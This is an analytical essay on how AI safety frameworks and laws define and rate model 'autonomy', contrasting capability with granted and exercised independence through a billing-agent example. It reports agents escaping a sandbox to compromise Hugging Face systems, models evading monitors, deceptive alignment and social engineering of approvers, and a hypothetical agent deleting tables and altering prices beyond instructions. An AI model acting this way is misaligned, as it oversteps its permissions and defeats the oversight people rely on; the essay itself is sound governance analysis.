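A significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model can also require a new assessment. OpenAI's examples are allowing customers to fine-tune the model, releasing the weights and adding significant features, all changes OpenAI makes itself. An employee at a customer company who pastes live billing keys into an overnight run changes that company's deployment at least as much, but OpenAI's rule doesn't cover it.

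The framework separates capability from permission most clearly in its list of safeguards against a misaligned model, one that causes harm by itself. OpenAI could support the safety of a deployment with any of five claims:

| Claim | Evidence in the billing case | What could invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks autonomous capability | It fails long repair tasks in good scaffolds | A stronger model or a better scaffold |
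| Its values prevent harmful actions | It avoids harm in new situations without instructions | Situations unlike those in the tests |
| It follows instructions | It leaves the customer table alone when told to | A vague or lost instruction |
| People and AI monitors catch bad actions | They stop planted faulty commands | A monitor that fails, or one nobody responds to |
| The system's design denies it the means | It has no account that can write to the database | A new credential or tool |

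OpenAI makes these claims, and the billing examples illustrate what each would involve. A "lack of autonomous capability" concerns the model, while the last claim concerns permissions and would hold even for a very strong model. A weak model in D and a strong model in A might both be safe, but the company would need different evidence for each and would have to watch for different changes.

### OpenAI's 2026 documents

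The phrase "level of autonomy" returned in May 2026 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation for its own approach, so both documents are in effect.

The newer framework defines loss of control as people's inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its three tiers describe capabilities "in light of a model's level of autonomy", its ability to deceive and its potential to take unauthorized action. A Tier 1 model reliably completes complex multistep tasks but falls short of human experts, and it deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests. A Tier 2 model has about as much impact as an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade several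 ways of detecting misbehavior. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works autonomously for "extended, sustained periods" and can hide from monitors that it is evading human control.

Each tier combines working ability with deception, so some models fit none of them. A model that works as well as an expert for days at a time but is poor at hiding anything is too capable for Tier 1 and not deceptive enough for Tier 2. The framework doesn't state how many hours count as "extended" or how often the model has to succeed, so two evaluators could disagree about Tier 3 after seeing the same results. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the self-improvement risks.

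Although the tiers don't account for deployment, OpenAI chooses mitigations based on both a model's capability and how the company releases and distributes it. OpenAI won't deploy the model if the remaining risk is too high.

#### Safeguards that depend on the model and its tools

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company said that "with the right tools and access" the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This claim describes the most Astra can do when given those tools and access, so it applies even to a copy that has no tools.

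By contrast, OpenAI's safeguards for its own research depend on a model's access to tools as well as its capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out new rules after the company's agents were involved in a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the requirement covers all use with tools.

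Under this rule, an Astra run needs monitoring in set-ups B, C and D, but not in A, where the model has no tools. A model much weaker than Sol doesn't trigger the rule even with tools. Monitoring everything would be simpler, but OpenAI estimates that its system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. The monitors pass suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

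The same August announcement promised changes to the Preparedness Framework to better reflect the capabilities of future models and "the environments in which they operate". In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a separate safety review at each stage from research to public release. During training, when OpenAI is less sure how a model will behave, it relies heavily on isolation and blocks access to the live internet. As the model gains access to real systems, its alignment and the controls around it matter more. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are enough for the model's "capabilities and access".

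That phrase describes a relation between a model and its deployment, which suits the billing case better than any of the numbered levels. It is harder for outsiders to check, though. They can compare a published test result with a published threshold, but OpenAI's own staff judge whether protections are "sufficient." The company's Safety Advisory Group may review that judgment, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it.

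### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind has also stopped using autonomy as a main heading. Its May 2024 framework listed Autonomy as a domain alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents. A model reached the threshold for that domain if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. A test of the whole sequence would provide the evidence, and the threshold would be the same for a model that Google offered only in a chat window.

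The next version, from February 2025, grouped the risks differently. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* describes its capability levels as covering misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. At least in the headings, the concern shifted from what a model can do by itself to whether it would undermine the people in charge. The mitigations for deceptive alignment include detection and monitoring, which are part of a deployment.

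Google DeepMind revised the framework again in September 2025 and April 2026, according to the version list in its *Frontier Safety*. The current edition, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), still starts from the capability levels of frontier models. It merges the domains for misalignment and machine-learning research and adds "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk notes the merger and welcomes the new levels, but objects that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment, with little outside accountability. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its assessments as "holistic", meaning that the company identifies risks and analyzes capabilities before explicitly deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

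Feng and colleagues, citing the October 2024 edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, report that it classifies systems with "low-level autonomous capabilities" as posing "significantly higher risk". "Capabilities" suggests the most a system can do, but "systems" could include a scaffold as well as a model. "Low-level" might mean a small amount of independence on any task or complete independence on simple ones. The calculator agent that runs unsupervised in the background has the second kind, and nobody would call it a significantly higher risk. An evaluator needs a list of tasks to apply the phrase, and the policy's thresholds do refer to particular tasks, such as AI research. Anthropic has since revised the policy, and METR's comparison uses version 2.2.

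### When one approval makes the difference

Feng and colleagues object to how Anthropic and Google DeepMind use these thresholds. Both companies tie risk to whether a system can complete certain tasks autonomously, such as earning its own revenue, and record the result as a success or a failure. But an agent that fails by itself may succeed with one click from its user, and the risk is then about the same as if it had succeeded alone. Feng and colleagues therefore want evaluators to examine how much of the task the agent completes alone and what help it needs for the rest.

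Suppose an attack on a company's network has ten steps, and a model can do all of them alone except the seventh, which needs a password that an accomplice could supply in a minute. The model's success rate is zero "without human intervention" but 100% with an accomplice who supplies that one password per attack. The model would not meet a threshold that counts only unaided success, even though one person could use it to supervise dozens of attacks a day.

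The objection is strongest against thresholds for misuse, because the person in the loop may be the attacker. It is weaker for a model that escapes its developer's control, because nobody is supposed to be helping it. But such a model might still trick an employee into giving the missing approval, which is presumably why OpenAI included "successful social engineering attacks when needed" in its definition of Long-range Autonomy.

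OpenAI's 2025 revision partly answers the objection. The 2023 version rated a model High for cybersecurity if it could do its work "without human intervention". Under the 2025 wording, a model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and end-to-end automation is one way to do that. The ten-step model might count as High under the new wording, because an accomplice who has to answer only one question is hardly a bottleneck. The High threshold for biology concerns how much a model helps a novice, so it assumes that a person is involved and has never required unaided work.

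The Critical threshold for cybersecurity still requires a model to find and develop exploits "without human intervention", or to plan and carry out new attack strategies given only a broad goal. A model that needs one hint could meet neither description. The certificate of each agent's level that Feng and colleagues prefer would not be enough either, because a ten-step agent certified at the approver level would look safer than one certified at the observer level. An evaluator would do better to report the success rate at each amount of human help, and how many minutes of human time that help takes.

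### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses autonomy to define which systems it covers. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. This definition attaches autonomy to the system, and the word "designed" makes the level depend on what the developer intended, as in the driving standard.

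A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, clarifies the phrase. As quoted by Cihon and colleagues, it says that systems have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some "capabilities to operate" without human intervention. This combines the two ordinary meanings of autonomy. "Independence of actions" fits what a deployment allows or what the system does in use, while "capabilities to operate" fits what the system could do. A system could have much of one and little of the other, and the recital doesn't explain how to combine them.

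This matters little for deciding what the Act covers, because "some degree" is an easy requirement to meet. Even the chat window in A probably meets it, since nobody intervenes between the employee's question and the model's answer. The definition excludes very simple software, but the Act has no numbered autonomy levels, so it doesn't rank B below D. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mostly on what people use it for.

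Cihon and colleagues cite 2005 guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, which defines a fully autonomous system as one "expected to accomplish its mission, within a defined scope, without human intervention". The guidance grades autonomy by factors such as mission complexity and environmental difficulty, so two systems with equally little human involvement may have different levels. Its definition includes a scope, as the one for cars does, but the EU's definition doesn't mention one.

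Autonomy appears again in Article 14, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. The oversight must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. If "level of autonomy" meant how little people are involved, this rule would be circular, because a provider could lower the level by adding oversight and would then need less of it. The rule makes more sense if autonomy here means how independently the system's design would let it act, before anyone decides on the oversight.

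#### Models with systemic risk

The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, and stricter ones where a model poses "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities behind such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, using criteria in Annex XIII. As adopted in 2024, these criteria include the model's size, training data and training computation, as well as benchmark results that consider "its level of autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to". The annex therefore attributes a level of autonomy to the model.

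It is unclear what evidence would establish that level. A provider could submit a time horizon measured in the best scaffold it has, which would approximate the ceiling, or a result from one standard scaffold. Both would be "benchmarks and evaluations" in the ordinary sense. A high result would not be necessary for designation, since the Commission weighs the criteria together.

It is also unclear which tools the annex means. A model's weights come with no tools. The provider's chat product adds web search, its coding product adds a command line, and a customer adds a database connection. A provider can list the tools it supplies, but not every tool that customers might connect. The annex does at least list tools as a separate item, so someone assessing a model can record its access to them without including it in the autonomy rating.

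The annex's criteria also include how many people and businesses use the model, and a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. These are facts about deployment, but they measure only how widely the model is used. Ten thousand companies using it as in set-up B count the same as ten thousand using it as in set-up D, because the criteria don't cover approval steps, credentials or monitoring.

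### Conduct without oversight in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, ties independence to a model's conduct. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One qualifying kind of incident is a model engaging in conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack or, if a person had done it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft.

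The wording matches exercised independence better than it matches any capability rating, because the question is whether people effectively controlled particular acts. To show that an incident fits the wording, investigators would need activity logs, approval records and evidence of what the approver knew. A high time horizon would show only that such conduct was possible. But developers have to assess the risk before an incident, which requires predicting how customers will run the model, and that is much harder than testing it.

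The word "meaningful" also lets the law cover approvals that are only a formality. Suppose an attacker runs a hundred extortion attempts at once and clicks "accept" on each message without opening it. A rating based on the approval rule would give that system a low autonomy level. Under SB 53, a court could still find that the oversight wasn't meaningful, though the law contains no test for this, such as a minimum review time. If the attacker instead read and edited every message, the model's conduct would have oversight, even though a criminal provided it.

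OpenAI describes the same risk but uses "autonomous conduct" in place of the law's phrase about oversight. It lists this conduct under loss of control, next to a model's evasion of its developer or user, while the California law treats unsupervised conduct and evasion of control as separate kinds of incident. For example, a model that carries out a theft overnight exactly as its user instructed acts unsupervised but does not escape anyone's control. OpenAI's definition would presumably cover this case because it explicitly includes autonomous conduct, but the loss of control heading suggests a narrower scope than the law's.

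New York's legislature passed a similar rule in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. The rule applied only when a model acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill also counted autonomous behavior that no user had requested as a safety incident in some circumstances. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

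Acting without a request differs from acting without oversight. In set-up B, the system might draft an unrequested change to the customer table, which the employee sees and rejects. In D, the system might delete the table exactly as the employee instructed that evening, while nobody is awake to oversee it. Incident reports that cover only one of these kinds of action would miss some cases of the other.

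### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the government published in January 2026, is voluntary guidance for organizations that deploy agents. It distinguishes an agent's range of actions from its autonomy. The range of actions depends on the tools and permissions the organization supplies, while autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and how much people are involved. The organization chooses both, so autonomy in this framework is close to granted independence.

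This approach distinguishes C from D by their permissions and B from D largely by their oversight. A company can apply it without knowing the model's ceiling, which customers usually have no way to measure. However, two agents with the same tools and approval rules get the same rating even if one uses a much weaker model, so the company has to test separately whether the agent can do the job and whether it follows its instructions.

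The table lists the texts with the thing that each one rates and the meaning of autonomy that its wording implies.

| Text | Thing rated | Reading of autonomy implied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023, "Model autonomy" | The model, in the strongest version that testers can build | Capability ceiling, except that escape also depends on security |
| OpenAI, 2025, Long-range Autonomy | The model | Ability to complete a long, harmful task without direction |
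| OpenAI, 2025, AI Self-improvement | The model's effect on research at OpenAI | Acceleration of research; independence required only at Critical |
| OpenAI, May 2026, loss-of-control tiers | The model | Capability ceiling combined with the ability to deceive |
| OpenAI, November 2026, safety reviews | The model with its access and protections | Relation between model and deployment |
| Google DeepMind, 2024, Autonomy domain | The model | Ability to acquire resources and sustain copies of itself |
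| Anthropic, as Feng and colleagues quote it | "Systems" | Capability, with no task specified in the phrase |
| EU AI Act, Article 3 and its recital | The AI system as designed | Independence of action and capability together |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII, as adopted | The general-purpose model | Ceiling or result in a standard scaffold, with tools listed separately |
| California's SB 53 | A model's conduct in an incident | Exercised independence, judged by whether oversight was meaningful |
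| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | A model's conduct in an incident | Acting without intervention or, for some incidents, without a request |
| Singapore's framework for agents, 2026 | The agent as an organization deploys it | Granted independence, separate from permissions |

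## Mistaken inferences between model and deployment

An argument can use a fact about a model to support a claim about a product that uses it, or the reverse. The four arguments below often start from a true premise but go wrong by leaving something out.

### "It did long tasks alone, so products built on it work unsupervised"

1. In a test, the model completed long tasks without human help.
2. The product runs on this model.
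3. So the product works for long periods without supervision.

Ian King, writing in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, reads METR's chart as showing how long an AI system will keep working before it "gets lost, stuck or needs help". MindStudio, a software vendor, calls Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon "a half-life for unsupervised work".

METR rejects this reading in its frequently asked questions. METR (2026), written by a main contributor to the original time-horizon paper, also lists it first among misinterpretations. The time horizon does not measure how closely people supervise the model.

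The argument holds only if the product gives the system as much freedom as the test did. In METR's tests, as in C and D, nobody approves the agent's actions. In A, a model with a 12-hour horizon changes nothing until an employee copies its suggestion across, and in B it waits for approval at every edit.

The product's work also has to resemble the test. The same METR author reports that horizons for visual computer use, where a model works from what is on a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. At that ratio, a model with a five-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 3 to 7.5 minutes for on-screen work. A billing product that uses this model to click through web forms could then fail at jobs far shorter than five hours.

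The conclusion is reasonable if customers do switch approvals off, the scaffold is as good as the one in the test, and the jobs are similar. Product settings and logs can show whether customers switch approvals off, but a test of the model can't.

A five-hour horizon supports the weaker conclusion that somebody could build a product that completes similar software tasks alone about half the time. It doesn't show that companies would use the product that way. According to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, even Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of roughly 16 hours won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control.

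### "It asks before acting, so the model is low in autonomy and risk"

1. The product asks a person before it acts.
2. A system that asks before acting has little autonomy.
3. A system with little autonomy poses little risk.
4. So the model has little autonomy and poses little risk.

This inference draws a conclusion about a model from premises about a product. The software forces the pause in B, and the same model runs without that pause in D.

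It is also false that little autonomy means little risk. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual study of catastrophic risk, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that a system with little autonomy could assist a harmful user, and that a single action can matter even if the system doesn't operate for long. In B, for example, the person clicking "approve" might be stealing from the company.

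Zheng and colleagues come close to this argument when they write that for most applications "risks at A1 are acceptable given full human control". But their claim is about applications and allows for exceptions, and they also warn that a system that only gives advice can make people's decisions worse. It would be a mistake to apply a favorable verdict on one application to the model inside it.

Requiring approval lowers the risk of each action, but the total risk can still be higher if the system proposes many more actions. Suppose 1% of the changes a system proposes are harmful. An employee in B who receives 2,000 proposals a month and catches three-quarters of the 20 harmful ones still lets 5 through. An unattended system that makes 100 changes a month makes about one harmful change.

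If the software enforces approval for every tool, and the approver is honest, competent and has time to look, the deployment grants the model little independence and has a lower risk of accidents than it would without the approval step. This doesn't show whether the model itself tends to ask for approval.

### "People let it run longer, so the model has improved"

1. People now let the system run longer before stepping in.
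2. People step in less when the model is better.
3. So the model has improved.

King makes roughly this argument too. He describes people who leave Claude Code running and come back to significant progress, attributes the change to growing capabilities, and says METR's chart measures it.

People step in less when the model is better, but also for other reasons. The vendor may have changed the default approval mode, or the employee in B may have tired of clicking. The mix of users may also have changed. Suppose 90% of users are beginners whose runs average one minute and 10% are experienced users whose runs average 20. The overall average is 2.9 minutes. If the experienced group grows to 30%, the average rises to 6.7 minutes, although nobody has changed how they work.

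Even specialists have trouble identifying what caused the jump in agents' usefulness around Christmas 2025. *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) quotes Lukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the network design behind today's language models, as saying that the cause was hard to identify because the harness, the later stages of training and the underlying models had all changed. McAteer thinks models and harnesses improved together.

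Anthropic notes that a better model can shorten runs, since it may do the same work faster. A customer who switches to a less capable model might therefore see longer runs.

King was probably right that models had improved. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR's estimate rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. But the evidence comes from METR's tests, which gave both models the same tasks, and users' habits add little to it.

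An analyst could soundly attribute longer turns to the model if the same people gave the same kinds of jobs to the same scaffold, with the same default settings, and only the model changed. Usage records could help if they included model and scaffold versions. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, for example, combines activity data from Claude Code with productivity data from GitHub, and counts a turn as everything between one human input and the next. An analyst would also need to know which model and scaffold produced each turn before attributing longer turns to the model.

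### "It was rated at this level, so it still is"

1. Assessors gave the system a level.
2. The company has since installed a new model or scaffold.
3. It is still the same system.
4. So it still has that level.

The mistake is to assume that the system is still the same. A product may keep its name, login and permissions after most of what the assessors tested is gone. Thoughtworks' *The harness is a product* says that a small team can change the harness in an afternoon, and warns that often nobody is accountable for it.

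Researchers who propose ratings for agents generally reject this inference, as Feng and colleagues do with their certificates. But Zheng and colleagues come close to making it. They write that as verification tools mature, parts of their field-report system may advance toward A3 "without reassessing the underlying C3 capability". Yet their capability rating covers the whole composed system, including its verification tools, so better tools could change that rating.

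How much of a rating survives depends on what it measured and which part the company replaced.

| Rating | After a new model | After a new scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Capability ceiling | Measure again | Still valid as a lower bound, which the new scaffold may raise |
| Result in one standard scaffold | Measure again | Still valid for the standard scaffold |
| Granted independence | Enforced limits carry over if they hold against the new model; instructed limits need new evidence | Check every limit, because the scaffold enforces many of them |
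| Exercised independence | Collect new logs | Collect new logs |

Assessors can also make mistakes when developers replace the model and the harness at the same time, because abilities can move from one to the other. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes research in which developers train a model on behavior that a specialized harness produced, and the model keeps that behavior after they remove the harness. An assessor who saw the simpler new harness might lower the agent's autonomy level, even though the agent could do as much as before.

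*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* proposes that an agent should not automatically keep its authority after a change that could affect the evidence that justified it. This applies even when only the agent's surroundings change. For example, a trading agent that passed its tests in calm markets might be limited to making recommendations during a severe disruption.

Shajari also covers approvals given before a change in authority. Suppose the system in D gets approval for a command at 6 p.m. and queues it, and the company cuts the system's authority at midnight. Without another check, the command still runs at 2 a.m. Under Shajari's scheme, each approval carries the version number of the authority it relied on, and the software next to the database rejects the approval if that number is out of date. Shajari tested this with one trading set-up and a simulated broker, so the tests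 show that the mechanism can work there but provide little evidence about other fields.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter rule that is easier to apply. Its certificate covers one exact combination of agent code, model version and reference model of the business domain, and any change to these voids it. This catches changes that nobody thought important, but a company that updates its scaffold every week would rarely hold a valid certificate. Shajari's selective approach takes less work to run, but somebody has to keep an accurate list of what each piece of evidence depends on.

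A company needs either a record showing that nothing relevant has changed or a new test to infer that a level still applies. Many companies would not know that they needed a new test. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, a checklist for security managers, suggests asking vendors whether they tell customers when a tool's model changes. It also recommends an expiry date for every level. When a level that lets the AI act without approval expires, the AI would need approval again until the accountable person renews the level.

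### The case for rating models

All four mistakes come from treating a model and its deployment as one thing. That is a reason to avoid ratings that mix the two, but there are good reasons to rate a model on its own.

Developers have to choose safeguards before they know how customers will use a model, and they can't list every scaffold it will run in. Anthropic, for example, has only limited visibility into what its customers build. If someone steals the weights, or the developer publishes them, a rating of the developer's own product becomes irrelevant because the product's approval steps no longer apply.

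Developers also use models internally, sometimes with fewer limits than customers face, and those limits can fail. Shaket's *Agent harness engineering* (2026) recounts that in July 2026, agents in a test by a leading AI company escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems. *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, in War on the Rocks, cites reports by OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research that the agents had found shared infrastructure through which they could communicate. A description of the intended set-up would have listed the sandbox and so misled anyone who relied on it.

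Opponents of model ratings have a good answer on internal use, because a developer's internal deployments are the easiest to rate. The developer can't list its customers' scaffolds, but it can list its own, along with every credential and network connection. Shaket argues that capabilities are moving into the model while permissions, sandboxes and policies have to be enforced as infrastructure, which suggests examining the infrastructure.

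The supporters can accept this and still need the model's rating, because a reviewer can't judge whether a sandbox is good enough without knowing what the model can do.

Opponents of rating the model itself have no comparable answer for stolen or published weights, because no deployment exists yet to rate. They can only argue that a rating made for this purpose shouldn't be applied to every product that uses the model.

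### The case against rating models

The opponents' best argument is that nobody can observe a ceiling over scaffolds that don't exist yet. Even the ceiling in known scaffolds is becoming hard to find. METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR's estimates require some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, and that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. In March, METR (2026) noted that its suite had only about 230 tasks and none longer than 30 hours. Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of METR's November update that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

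The other argument is that a single label hides who gave the model its access and permissions. Suppose a newspaper reports that "a highly autonomous model" deleted the customer records in D. That description leaves out the employee who pasted in the live keys, the manager who removed the approval step and the vendor that shipped a permissive default. Each of them could have prevented the loss, but the label gives nobody a reason to ask them about it.

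A label also depends on where someone draws the boundary of the system it describes. *Differences between Industrial Models of Autonomy and Systemic Models of Autonomy* (Lodwich, 2016) grades systems by how well they preserve themselves. A vacuum cleaner is at level 0 on this scale, while a system that also includes the people who keep buying and replacing vacuum cleaners is at level 1. The paper is an opinion piece without peer review, but the billing case shows the same effect, because whether the database counts as part of the system depends on who is describing it.

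Supporters of model ratings can reply that many decisions don't require knowing a model's exact ceiling. If tests show that a model can do at least five hours of skilled work alone, and the developer's rule requires stronger security at four hours, the developer knows enough to act. Supporters can also drop the word "autonomy", publish the figure as tested capability, and let each customer record the permissions it grants.

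Renaming the rating solves the problem of who granted what if readers use the new name. King and MindStudio show that they may not, since both treated METR's figure as unsupervised working time, which METR had never claimed to measure. The reply about the ceiling only half succeeds, because a lower bound can show that a model needs safeguards but not that it is too weak to need them. A developer that wanted to publish weights only for models with a horizon below 16 hours could not have shown that Opus 4.6 qualified, because the interval for its horizon extends to 66 hours.

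### Matching ratings to decisions

The dispute is easier to settle one decision at a time.

| Decision | Rating to start from | What else the decision needs |
|---|---|---|
| Securing or releasing weights | The model's capability ceiling, including fine-tuned versions | How hard evaluators tried, and a margin for better scaffolds |
| Approving a deployment | Granted independence, with its enforced limits | Tested ability in the same scaffold on similar jobs |
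| Investigating an incident | Exercised independence, from logs | The permissions in force at that moment, and who set them |

Approval steps and sandboxes shouldn't count in a model's favor when a developer decides whether to release its weights. That decision needs a larger safety margin than decisions about security do, because a developer that underestimates a model can strengthen its security later but can't take back weights that others have copied.

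Before approving a deployment, a company should decide how often the system may fail, then look up the model's horizon at the matching success rate. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. METR found in March that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve could raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%, which would put this one at 54 minutes at most. Both 80% figures are far below five hours, so the company shouldn't use the 50% horizon to approve D for five-hour repairs. Some work needs a success rate above 98% to be worth automating, according to the METR author who lists the misinterpretations.

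The company can set separate rules for each kind of action by using the checklist for security managers, which sorts actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting.

Investigators need records of what happened. *Soei* (2026), a study of logs from AI software development, suggests that a record should show which agent, session and model made a change, and on whose instruction. It should also show whether independent evidence that the change works is newer than the change, whether the record is complete, and whether sensitive data leaked. There was a person at the end of every episode in the study, but about one in four episodes that changed code ended without verification.

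A capability rating can still help an investigator. If tests show that the model can find a forgotten password alone, it could have found the one it used without anyone supplying it. But a poor test result doesn't rule this out, because tests give only a lower bound on what the model can do.

### A three-part report for one agent

Suppose the company in the billing case wants to run a safer version of D. The figures below are invented, but a company could collect real data for each one.

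#### Tested ability

The report names the model and the scaffold, with the version of each. The scaffold supplies a command line, a program that runs the billing tests, and a copy of the database. Engineers replayed 60 past repair jobs on isolated copies without helping the agent.

| Time a skilled engineer needs | Jobs | Correct repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 30 | 28 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 20 | 13 |
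| Over 4 hours | 10 | 4 |

The agent repaired 45 out of 60, or 75%, but it is much better at short jobs than at long ones. Its 28 out of 30 on short jobs is consistent with a true success rate from about 79% to 98%. The engineers also ran the same model in a plain loop, where it repaired 41. They report both results, so readers know that 45 is the better of two attempts and that a third scaffold might give a higher score.

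The failures matter as well. In 3 of the 15 failed jobs, the agent deleted a table before checking that the backup was current.

#### Granted independence

Because of those three failures, the company decided to hold every deletion until an engineer answers.

| Action | Without a person's approval | Enforced limit | Instructed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Billing code, logs, customer table | The account can't open payroll or email | None |
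| Write | Billing code and invoice table | Software copies the table before each change | Change only the dates |
| Send | Nothing | No connection except to the database | None |
| Spend | Computing time | $50 a night | None |
| Delete | Nothing | Software holds the command until an engineer answers | Check the backup before asking |

The report also names the operations manager who approved these grants and gives their expiry date, three months later. Only the instruction "Change only the dates" protects the prices in the invoice table.

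#### Exercised independence

The logs cover 30 nights. The median run lasted 2 hours 10 minutes and the longest 6 hours 40 minutes. On 21 nights the agent finished without human input. On 6 nights it stopped at a held deletion, and on 3 it stopped to ask a question that no rule required.

Only those 3 stops are evidence about the model's tendency to ask. Someone who counted all 9 would credit the model with stops that the approval rule caused, and might then conclude that the company could safely remove the rule. Without the rule, the agent would have tried to delete something on 6 of the 30 nights while everyone was asleep.

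In the mornings, engineers accepted 22 of the repairs, corrected 5 and undid 3. A second engineer rechecked 10 of the accepted repairs and found a fault in one. The checklist for security managers gives two reversals in a quarter as an example of when to revisit a level, so the three undone repairs are enough to prompt a review.

On one night, the agent changed prices as well as dates. One breach in 30 nights is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 17%, so the company can't tell whether to expect another this month or next year. It can avoid having to estimate the rate by replacing the agent's direct access to the invoice records with a tool that edits only dates. The limit on prices then moves from the last column of the table to the one before it.

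If the company installs a newer model, the engineers have to replay the 60 jobs, recheck the enforced limits and restart the count of nights from zero.
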